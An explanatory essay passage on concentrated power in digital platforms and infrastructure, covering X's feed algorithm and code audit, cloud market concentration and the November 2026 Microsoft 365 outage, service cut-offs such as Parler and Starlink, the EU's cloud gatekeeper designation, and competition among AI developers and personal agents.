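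Journalists reported that Twitter had altered the algorithm to favour Musk's posts, but he denied it. Repairing a fault could also have made his posts more visible, but it would not easily explain why the surge in new people quoting him soon faded. The extra visibility seems to have influenced what people discussed, because words from his posts spread more widely in Facebook and Instagram posts about him. It did not necessarily win people over, since #BlockElon, a call to block his account, became Twitter's top trending hashtag on 15 February.

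Musk's prominence may also have helped other accounts. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected that month. In a politically balanced group of 376 users, Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the algorithmic feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts in general also reached more people through the algorithm.

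That advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for other characteristics, including how much agitating material an account posted and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Contact with Musk had the strongest association with greater reach of everything they measured. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if politics made no difference. Left-leaning accounts still lost some reach after the same adjustments.

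The study does not establish cause, because Musk may have replied to accounts that were already spreading. Its data also cover the days of his own surge, so they may overstate his usual influence. But if the explanation is right, Twitter could give conservatives more reach without a rule favouring them. A system that rewards conflict helps whichever side provokes more of it, and an owner who is also the platform's most prominent user can raise an ally's profile by replying to them.

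### Can outsiders check?

Researchers without access to a platform's internal data often cannot tell a deliberate boost from ordinary popularity. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) studied view counts for about 35 million posts on X about the 2024 US election. They found that Donald Trump's median post was about four times as visible as Kamala Harris's, after adjusting for each author's popularity. The view counts are consistent either with X promoting Trump's posts or with people sharing them more eagerly. Posts with links to other websites got much less visibility, but the researchers found no systematic penalty for particular viewpoints or communities.

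X deserves some credit for publishing its code, since no other very large platform had released so much. When it published the first version in 2023, Musk said that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. In a November 2026 audit, Bekavac and Mayer examined how much outsiders can learn from the 2025 version.

The code runs to about 615,000 lines, so they worked backwards from the finished feed, following each decision to the software and data behind it. They set aside code that the feed no longer uses, then sorted the components into four classes.

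| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its settings | The 48-hour age limit |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the settings X uses | The reduction for posts by strangers |
| III: interface only | That the code calls another system, and what it gets back | The ranking model |
| IV: opaque | Little more than a name | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear |

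Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, places where the code X published depends on something it did not release. Two of these are the ranking model and the real values of the 30 ranking weights, which the published code sets to zero by default. Without those values, nobody outside X can work out which of two posts would rank higher.

In 2023, the code quadrupled the scores of posts from authors with a paid checkmark when ranking them for their followers, and doubled the scores for everyone else. That rule no longer applies in the 2025 version, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status. Outsiders cannot tell whether paying for a checkmark still buys a larger audience.

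Checking the feed became harder in 2025, when X added its own large language model, Grok. If X turns the feature on, Grok supplies 13 pieces of information about each post, including whether it is spam, low quality or "slop". Outsiders can see the filters that use some of these labels, but not Grok's instructions or its definition of spam. X had at least published the design of its earlier safety classifiers. Even if X released Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor who reran the model might get a different label for the same post.

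One of the labels Grok gives a post is its political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code also has a function that X can turn on to record how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it shows each user. The release does not reveal what X would do with those records.

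Some secrecy is justified, because spammers would exploit a complete set of rules. But outsiders cannot judge which omissions are necessary, or confirm that the published code is what X runs. The audit also does not cover the rewritten version X published in January 2026. Researchers, who have a legal right in the EU to request some internal data, can still use the list of dead ends to decide what to ask for. Ordinary users whose posts suddenly reach fewer people have no comparable way to find out whether X changed a weight, so they have little basis for contesting the drop.

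### What could this do in an election?

Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions rather than votes, and someone can object to a prosecution without changing how they vote. The researchers mention one experiment that came closer to measuring votes. In it, people who left Facebook during the 2020 election reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the difference did not meet that study's own threshold for statistical significance.

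For a rough sense of scale, suppose 5 million people vote in a state and 23% of them use X, the share of Americans that Nyhan and colleagues give for Twitter. Suppose also that the algorithm affects all of these users as much as it affected the people who switched it on in the experiment.

5 million × 0.23 = 1.15 million users

1.15 million × 0.055 ≈ 63,000 people with a different view of the Trump investigations

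If one in ten of those people voted for the other candidate as a result, about 6,300 votes would change sides and the margin would move by 12,600. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by just under 12,000 votes out of about 5 million.

Most of these assumptions favor a large effect. The one in ten is a guess, and the true figure could be close to zero. Most users already have the algorithm on, and occasional users probably respond less than the active users in the experiment. Many of the people who shifted may have been planning to vote Republican anyway. An effect of this size might decide an extremely close election, but it could not overturn a five-point lead, or 250,000 votes in this state. Nobody knows whether the effect grows over years of use or levels off after a few weeks.

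An owner might achieve more by influencing who votes. In an experiment during the 2010 congressional elections, 61 million Facebook users saw messages encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because of the messages' effect on their friends. Together, that is five to six extra votes for every 1,000 people who saw a message. The experiment did not favour a party, but an owner could show such a message only to one candidate's likely supporters. If 2 million of them saw it, the same rate would produce about 11,000 votes. The rate might be lower in a presidential election, when campaigns are already urging people to vote.

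Newspaper and television owners have always tried to sway voters, as defenders of the platforms can point out, and people hear about politics from many places besides X. But a slanted feed is harder to detect than a slanted newspaper. Everyone who buys a partisan newspaper sees the same front page, which rivals can criticise, whereas each user's feed is different and the public cannot see a change in its weights. People noticed Musk's surge because his posts were suddenly everywhere. An owner who gave one side's posts slightly more weight for a few months before an election would be much harder to catch. Even if the owner then restored the old weights, many users would still be following the accounts they had discovered in the meantime.

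## What follows when a few firms run the computers that others depend on?

A firm that runs the computers behind a service can take the whole service offline, on purpose or by mistake, which is a greater power than a feed owner's ability to make a post hard to find. Hospitals, courts, governments and AI developers rent these computers, mostly from the same few firms, so when one firm's equipment breaks, many of its customers lose service at once. A firm can also refuse to serve a customer, by its own choice or because a government orders it to.

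### From chips to app stores

An AI app on a phone depends on several layers of suppliers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, as do its rivals AMD and Google. TSMC needs machines that print extremely fine circuits with ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. Cloud providers install the chips in data centres and rent them out. The app reaches its users through Apple's or Google's app store.

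No single measure of share works for every layer. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's AI computing capacity comes from each designer's chips, while the market analysts TrendForce compare the revenue of firms that make chips for others. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of business spending on the cloud. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has counted how many phones run each operating system.

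| Layer | Leading firms | Share | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | Over 60% of AI computing capacity | Epoch AI, early 2026 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | About 71% of contract makers' revenue | TrendForce, third quarter of 2025 |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 26%, 19% and 16% of spending | Synergy, third quarter of 2026 |
| App stores | Apple, Google | 90–100% of UK mobile devices | CMA, October 2025 |

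Higher figures for Nvidia, often 80% or more, usually leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Nvidia's data-centre business has grown fast and, according to the company's accounts, brought in $51.2 billion of its $57 billion revenue in the three months to October 2025.

The cloud estimates roughly match the companies' accounts. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reported sales of $46 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or 27% of the $168 billion Synergy counted. Google Cloud's $30.7 billion would be 18%, but that includes office software, which probably explains Synergy's lower figure. The three firms' combined share slipped from 62% to 61% in a year, although Google gained three percentage points and Amazon lost three. American providers are especially strong in Europe, where local firms had only 15% of the market in 2024, according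 to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026).

### Why the layers have so few firms

Building at this scale costs more than most firms can raise. TSMC planned to invest at least $40 billion in 2025, and Amazon expected to invest about $125 billion, much of it in data centres and chips. A large provider can also keep its machines busier, because a shop that needs extra capacity in December shares them with customers whose busy season is in spring. A smaller firm has to buy enough machines for its own peak and leave some idle for the rest of the year.

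When chips are scarce, suppliers favour buyers who can commit early. Marciniak points out that the largest firms can reserve capacity years in advance, while a newcomer may have to wait even if it has the money. But suppliers also depend on their largest buyers. Two customers accounted for 39% of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 2025, so Nvidia had good reason not to offend either.

The CMA found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. In the lock-in model described earlier, the switching cost, s, is large, while b is small because a hospital gains little from other hospitals using the same cloud.

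A business moving 100 terabytes to another cloud provider would probably spend far more on engineers than on the fees for taking its data out. At Amazon's usual US list prices, which start at nine cents a gigabyte, those fees come to roughly $8,000. An application written for one provider's database may need rewriting for another's, and staff may have to rebuild its security settings and learn new tools. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all agreed in 2024 to waive the fees for customers who leave completely, and the EU's Data Act will ban switching charges from 12 January 2027. Fees remain a bigger obstacle to using two clouds at once than to switching, because the customer pays again each time data moves between them.

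A low switching rate can mean that customers are satisfied or that they find it difficult to leave. Kirkwood reports that the investigation preceding the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026) found that proprietary technical features do make leaving difficult.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many organisations lost access to Microsoft 365, the package that includes Outlook email and Teams. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, though its severity varied by place and time (365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026)). Within about an hour, users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems, according to Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026).

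Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden defect that it had introduced in a July update to the Windows software on its gateway servers, which pass traffic to its email service. Its tests missed the defect because they focused on weaker machines, and the problem was worse on newer ones with more processing cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

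The servers ran without trouble for more than three months. Then maintenance reduced their capacity, Teams traffic moved onto them and North America reached its daily peak. Microsoft said the servers would normally have handled all three at once. This time some froze, and a feature meant to protect customers from the loss of one server automatically redirected traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

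Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as it came back. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes were also little help with one that was months old, so engineers had to write and install a new update.

In Britain, a Microsoft outage disrupted email at almost all NHS trusts. Some hospitals went back to paper records, and some cancelled operations, including caesareans. Courts postponed hearings, and police forces could not receive online crime reports. A minister told Parliament that emergency departments had stayed open, but conceded that a longer outage could have been more serious (Breese (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*). Elsewhere, the outage affected users including banks, county sheriffs and pharmacies, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft outage exposes global reliance on core tech providers*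 (2026).

Preparation made a difference in Parliament, where the House of Commons sat as normal on the Friday and email was back by 18:00. Parliament's managers credited continuity plans and noted that some of its systems do not use Microsoft (UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Digital Service* (2026)). Northern Ireland's health service does not rely mainly on Microsoft either (Lowden and Pye (2026), *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*).

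The accountability test can apply to the choices behind an outage, such as which machines to test, even though an outage is not a decision to harm anyone. Microsoft did well on disclosure, giving customers a preliminary explanation within three days and a 15-page final report a week after the outage began. But Microsoft investigated itself, and customers could not leave in the middle of the outage. Hospitals also cancelled operations for patients who had no contract with Microsoft.

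Customers have only a small contractual remedy. Microsoft has long promised in its standard terms that email will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A customer that lost email for the whole outage would have had it for 96.7% of the month. Under the usual scale, that customer would get a credit of half the monthly fee, regardless of what a hospital or its patients lost.

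A failure in rented computing can disable products from many firms, unlike a failure in a finished product such as Microsoft 365. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database service in Virginia. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and affected Snapchat, Signal, British banks and the UK tax authority's website, among many others. Signal, a private messaging service whose leaders often criticise large technology firms, was running partly on Amazon's machines. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, said afterwards that it had no practical alternative to renting from one of a few large providers.

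### Would customers be safer on their own?

Defenders of the large providers say that outages like these attract attention because they are rare and visible, while thousands of small failures in companies' own server rooms go unnoticed. A large provider can employ security specialists around the clock, replace broken machines within minutes and keep copies of data in several countries, which few hospitals could do.

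In October 2023, criminals stole the British Library's data and destroyed many of its servers. In its own review, the library blamed the slow recovery mainly on old systems it ran itself. Its cloud-based systems, including payroll, kept working. In 2022, Ukraine's government changed the law so that it could move official records to foreign clouds, out of reach of Russian missiles. One such missile struck a government data centre early in the invasion.

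Large providers make serious security mistakes. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. A US government review board concluded that the break-in was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. A single key could not have opened accounts at so many organisations if each had run its own email.

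Both sides can be right, because moving to a shared provider can lower the average customer's risk while raising the risk to the whole country. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own email, and each system fails on three random days a year. On average, fewer than one hospital is without email on any given day, and its neighbours can help. Now suppose all 100 move to a provider that fails on one day a year. Each hospital loses email for one day instead of three, but they all lose it on the same day, so none of them can help the others.

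Each manager in this example is right to move. None has much reason to pay extra for a different provider just to make the whole health service more resilient, so a government may have to require or fund it. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, told Breese that leaving Microsoft and Amazon immediately would be impossible, but that Britain could spread its critical services over at least a couple more providers. Staff would then have to maintain more than one system, and a badly run second system may give attackers a way in.

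### Amazon and Parler

Having a second provider ready also helps if the first one refuses service. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had no second provider ready. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the site's hosting the following night. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence and that Parler could not police such material effectively. Google and Apple removed the app from their stores that weekend.

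Parler sued Amazon, arguing that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice and that Amazon had conspired against it with Twitter, a competitor. Amazon replied that it could suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found little evidence of a conspiracy and thought Parler unlikely to win its contract claim. Parler returned to the web in mid-February with a smaller host, but Apple did not let the app back into its store until that spring.

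Parler did better on the accountability test than the German sellers whose accounts Amazon used to close without explanation. It knew the reason, and an independent judge heard its case within days. But the judge mainly considered whether Amazon had kept to a contract that Amazon had written. Parler could also leave, but it was offline for five weeks, which a less well-known service might not survive. Its users had no part in the dispute, and most had not posted threats.

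Few people would want a law that forced a host to carry incitement to violence. A longer notice period would have left posts online that Amazon considered dangerous, just after a deadly riot. A reasonable compromise might let a host act at once in an emergency but guarantee the customer a quick independent hearing and a copy of its data.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's army after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukrainian forces tried to attack the Russian fleet near Crimea with sea drones that relied on Starlink, but the drones lost their connection. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk denied this, and Isaacson corrected the account. Musk said the area already had no coverage, and that he refused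 an emergency request to provide it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. He also said US sanctions prevented him from serving Crimea without the government's approval.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a separate incident from late September 2022. Three people familiar with the matter said that Musk had ordered Starlink shut down in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive. At least 100 terminals went offline and, according to a Ukrainian official, troops lost contact and an attempt to encircle Russian forces failed. SpaceX called the story inaccurate, and Musk has said he would never turn Starlink off in Ukraine.

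Even by Musk's own account of the Crimean attack, a private citizen made a military decision for a country at war. Ukraine could ask him to reconsider, but no court or official could review his refusal in time, and no other company offered a comparable network. Musk's defenders can fairly answer that SpaceX had sent terminals when Ukraine urgently needed them, that a company should not have to join an attack it thinks could start a wider war, and that this was a matter for governments. The Pentagon took on some of that responsibility in 2023, when it began buying Starlink service for Ukraine under contract. This made SpaceX answerable to the Pentagon, though not directly to Ukraine.

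### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court over its investigations of Americans and Israelis. The first target was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies that provide services to a person under sanctions risk heavy penalties. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

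Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection" from Microsoft's services. Both statements fit the news report if the court kept its service while the official lost his. They do not make clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him.

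This case resembles the pressure on platforms that Jack Balkin described, except that the pressure was a formal legal order. An appeal to Microsoft would have achieved little, because Microsoft could not lift the sanctions. The prosecutor's dispute was with the US government, and he would have had to pursue it in American courts. He could change his own email provider quickly, but an institution with hundreds of staff needs much longer. The International Criminal Court confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

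In July 2025, Microsoft cut off the email and Teams accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that European sanctions did not apply in India, and Microsoft restored the service within about a week. Nayara could bring the case in a court in its own country, and no American law barred Microsoft from restoring the service.

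### Governments and AI developers as customers

Governments regulate cloud providers but also rent services from them. Breese reports that as many as 99% of British civil servants use Microsoft to communicate. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, complained that the government could not tell her committee how much it was spending on digital services or with whom (UK Parliament's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026)). A government without this information is badly placed to negotiate with suppliers or to plan for one failing.

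Foreign governments also have to consider American law. In June 2025, a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had not happened. France has been building its own open-source office tools for public servants. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, said Britain may not yet have a product good enough to replace the American ones. British firms receive less than £1 of every £6 that the British public sector spends with its largest technology suppliers.

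AI developers depend on these firms for a different reason. They need more compute than they can build in time. In late 2025, OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud and $38 billion on Amazon's, and Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also develop their own models and own stakes in one or both of these customers, so they can profit from a rival's success as well as their own. Amazon has a similar conflict of interest in its marketplace. Unlike most sellers there, a large AI developer can spread its work over several clouds and bargain hard, because its orders are worth so much.

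University researchers have much less bargaining power. Marciniak notes that providers give them free cloud credits, which let them do work they couldn't otherwise afford but may steer them towards topics that suit the provider's systems. A few AI developers are becoming suppliers themselves. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, and Anthropic first appeared in Synergy's ranking of the ten largest cloud firms in the third quarter of 2026, with 3% and 2% of the market respectively.

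### The EU's cloud gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure as the first cloud gatekeeper services under the Digital Markets Act. Neither met the law's usual thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers in the EU. These thresholds suit social networks better than clouds, since a cloud provider may have one contract with a bank and never learn how many people use the bank's app.

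The Commission can also designate a service after studying its market. In its preliminary position in June, it cited high switching costs and said AI tools had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It based its final decision partly on Amazon's and Microsoft's lead of nearly two decades and their importance to industries such as healthcare and finance, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026).

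Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they do not. Kirkwood singles out two duties. The two companies may not restrict users from switching between software services that run on their clouds, which could stop a provider from tying its own database or AI tools to the computing it rents out. They must also let users transfer their data continuously and in real time, so a business could keep an up-to-date copy with another provider, which would help it survive an outage or a suspension.

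A customer needs more than a copy of its data, because the software that uses the data may still work on only one cloud. The designation also covers Azure but not Microsoft 365, which failed in November. The act does not set reliability standards or require a provider to keep serving a customer under American sanctions. Lawmakers had few cloud services in mind when they wrote most of its duties, and the Commission is still investigating whether the act suits the cloud.

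When the investigation began in 2025, Amazon argued that customers had plenty of choice and that new rules could raise costs and discourage invention. Amazon has since lost three points of market share, which gives the argument some support. But AWS's sales grew by 39% over the same year, in a market that grew by 55%. A provider can lose share in such a market because new customers go elsewhere, while those who built their systems on its cloud years ago remain as dependent as before.

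## Do AI models and assistants create new gatekeepers or new rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, are much younger than the large platform firms. OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, and several of its former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Defenders of the industry see their growth as proof that new firms can still challenge the large ones. Critics expect a few firms, most of them already dominant, to control the AI assistants that people will use to shop, read the news and access services. So far, the defenders have stronger evidence about models than about assistants.

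### Competition among AI developers

In October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Google has worked on AI for longer than Anthropic or OpenAI and designs its own chips, but that has not guaranteed it the lead. The OECD observes that language models have improved, prices have fallen and developers have repeatedly contested the lead, but it also sees structural risks to competition in the wider AI industry.

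Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, came second with 55. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Customers can switch to an open-weight model if the developer of a closed one raises its prices or changes its rules, but open-weight models are usually less capable.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Closed developers may have reached the same score earlier with models they kept private.

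Other comparisons give longer gaps. Epoch AI averages the gap over time on its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, same day | 6 months | Raschka |
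| Average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Open-weight models may do better on public questions because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. If so, the three-month figure makes these models look better than they are.

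Even an eight-month gap may not matter for routine work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that both open-weight and closed models can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but prices support its view that open-weight models put pressure on closed ones. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. A closed developer that doubled its prices for simple tasks would probably lose many customers. But a bank defending itself against hackers has more reason to pay for the best model.

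Downloading a model also protects a customer from losing access to it. In June 2025, Anthropic gave its customer Windsurf, a maker of coding software, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Anthropic's models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had its own coding product, Claude Code. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* describes this as a general conflict of interest, since developers supply models to companies they compete with and can cut those companies off at will. Windsurf could switch to other suppliers' models, but many of its customers wanted Claude.

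### Why the field could narrow

Few organisations can afford to build a leading model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Even open-weight models depend on developers with this much money. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full recipe for its training data, so a customer can keep using a downloaded model but depends on the developer for new ones.

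The newcomers also rely on outside money and computers, while the platform firms can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors, even after lowering its target, according to press reports cited in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Meta made $9.9 billion in profit in the third quarter, after a charge of almost the same size for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Its spending on AI was so high that slightly more cash left the company than came in, but advertising gives it a source of funds that OpenAI lacks.

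The cloud providers own large stakes in these newcomers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025. These stakes do not let the cloud providers dictate what the newcomers build.

Open-weight developers can also run short of compute. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Publishing the weights spreads the model further by letting other companies run it, but many customers will still rent the machines they run it on from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

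Closed developers may gain another advantage from their users' feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that they could pull ahead by continually training their models on it. Moonshot cannot easily collect such feedback from a company that runs Kimi on its own servers. If the prediction is right, each extra user would make a closed model slightly better for everyone else, giving it the kind of network effect that made older platforms hard to challenge. The short gap between open and closed models in late 2026 gives little sign of this so far.

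### Early use of Muse and Dots

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for the general public. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can both access a user's emails, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first six weeks, Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October. A quarter of them used it every day, most commonly for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). These are Meta's own figures, and people who try a new product in its first weeks may be unusually keen. Muse is also still far smaller than Meta's older services, which have 3.64 billion daily users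 between them, but Meta can promote Muse on those services to an extent that a start-up could not match.

OpenAI launched Dots in September, at first only for people who paid $100 a month, and opened it to $20 subscribers and to Europe on 2 December. Cost was one reason for the delay, because an agent uses far more computing power than a chatbot. OpenAI says a new model does harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of the earlier cost. If costs keep falling, smaller companies may be able to offer agents too, although Meta can already afford to give Muse away.

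### How an agent could become a gatekeeper

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) that one or a few companies could come to dominate personal agents. Colville explains in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) that the companies want people to use a single assistant in place of dozens of apps and websites. This would save time but give the company that owns the assistant a say in almost everything its users do.

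Suppose someone's washing machine breaks and they ask their AI agent to buy another. The agent reads reviews, compares shops, chooses a machine and pays for it. The buyer never visits a shop's website, and a shop that the agent passed over may not know it lost a sale. If the buyer also uses the agent for groceries, holidays, news and official forms, one company stands between them and the shops, publishers and government offices they deal with. Once enough people use an agent this way, sellers depend on it to reach customers, and its owner becomes a gatekeeper.

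The owner could then charge sellers a commission. Meta has already announced that it will charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale. Zuckerberg said that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its existing apps and that he expects Muse to earn more. If "several hundred" means $300, a 3% commission would have to apply to $10,000 of purchases per person each year:

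$300 ÷ 0.03 = $10,000

At 15%, purchases of $2,000 would be enough. Meta may also earn money from subscriptions, but judging by these sums, it seems to hope either to handle a large part of a household's shopping or to charge much more than 3%. The smallest share of sellers' sales that Khan reported Amazon taking was 6%.

The company that owns an AI agent could also charge sellers for preference. A shopper can see when a search result is labeled "sponsored", but has no list to inspect when an agent simply buys something. News may be an early example. Sine (2026) writes in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper* that some publishers' licensing deals with AI companies help their articles appear prominently in AI answers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and would lose business if people stopped visiting websites. His example also has an innocent explanation,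 since an assistant may quote a licensed article simply because it has permission to.

Colville's most worrying prediction is about prices set for each person. An agent that has read its user's email might know that the washing machine broke yesterday, that guests arrive on Friday and that the user has just been paid. A seller with that information could charge more. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* describes agents as a dream scenario for this practice, which critics call surveillance pricing. An agent could instead protect its user by hiding their identity and checking the price at 20 shops. The outcome depends on whether the agent's owner earns more from the user or from the seller.

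Users could leave a disloyal agent for another, but switching may become harder over time. Muse stores preferences between sessions, so a new agent would have to learn them again, and the user would have to reconnect every account. In the lock-in model, this raises the switching cost, s. The benefit of having other people on the same service, b, is probably small at present, because Muse works just as well for someone whose friends use Dots. It could grow if shops connect only to the most popular agents. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, that would let people's agents deal directly with businesses' agents. If rival agents can use the standard on equal terms, a small newcomer could reach the same shops as Meta.

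The platform firms can also favour their own agents. By Colville's count, Google has linked its assistant to 29 of its other products, and Microsoft has linked its own to 18. Many people may use whichever agent is already on their phone, as with Google's search defaults. The EU's Digital Markets Act offers some protection. As *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* explains, it requires the owner of a dominant operating system to give rival agents the same access to a phone's features as its own agent has.

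Defenders of the industry reasonably reply that agents threaten the existing gatekeepers. An agent can keep comparing prices long after a person would stop, so it could send customers to small shops they would never have found on Amazon. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from ICLE, a think tank often sceptical of regulation, argues that agents may change digital markets so much that rules written for today's platforms soon become outdated. Amazon seems to take the threat seriously. In November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users, arguing that Comet put customers' data at risk. Agents from outside companies raise security problems, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep them out. In an earlier newsletter, the Open Markets Institute warned that an agent's success may come to depend on its connections with large platforms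 rather than its quality.

Six large developers are competing and most people have not yet chosen an agent, so nobody has the position that Colville fears. Charging commissions is a stated plan, while systematic paid placement and personalized pricing by agents are forecasts.

### Who gains and loses from ads in chatbots

Meta does not show ads inside Muse and promises to keep conversations away from its advertising systems. Until Meta releases a version that it cannot look into itself, that promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, though users could avoid them by paying for a subscription or accepting fewer free messages a day. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, equal to about 2% of the cash OpenAI expects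 to burn in 2026.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, built a mathematical model of how such a company would design its plans. They assume that the company has no competitors and that consumers differ in how much they value quality. The company chooses the quality, number of ads and price of each plan. Ads make a service less useful, because sponsored suggestions may suit users less well or users hold back private details. But a better service makes ads more valuable, because an AI model that can identify what users want can match them with the right advertisers.

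The company's main difficulty is that customers may leave the expensive plan for a good cheap one. It therefore offers nothing useful to the people who would pay least unless it can show them ads, which bring in money even from people who pay nothing. As a result, ads make some users of the plan with the most ads better off.

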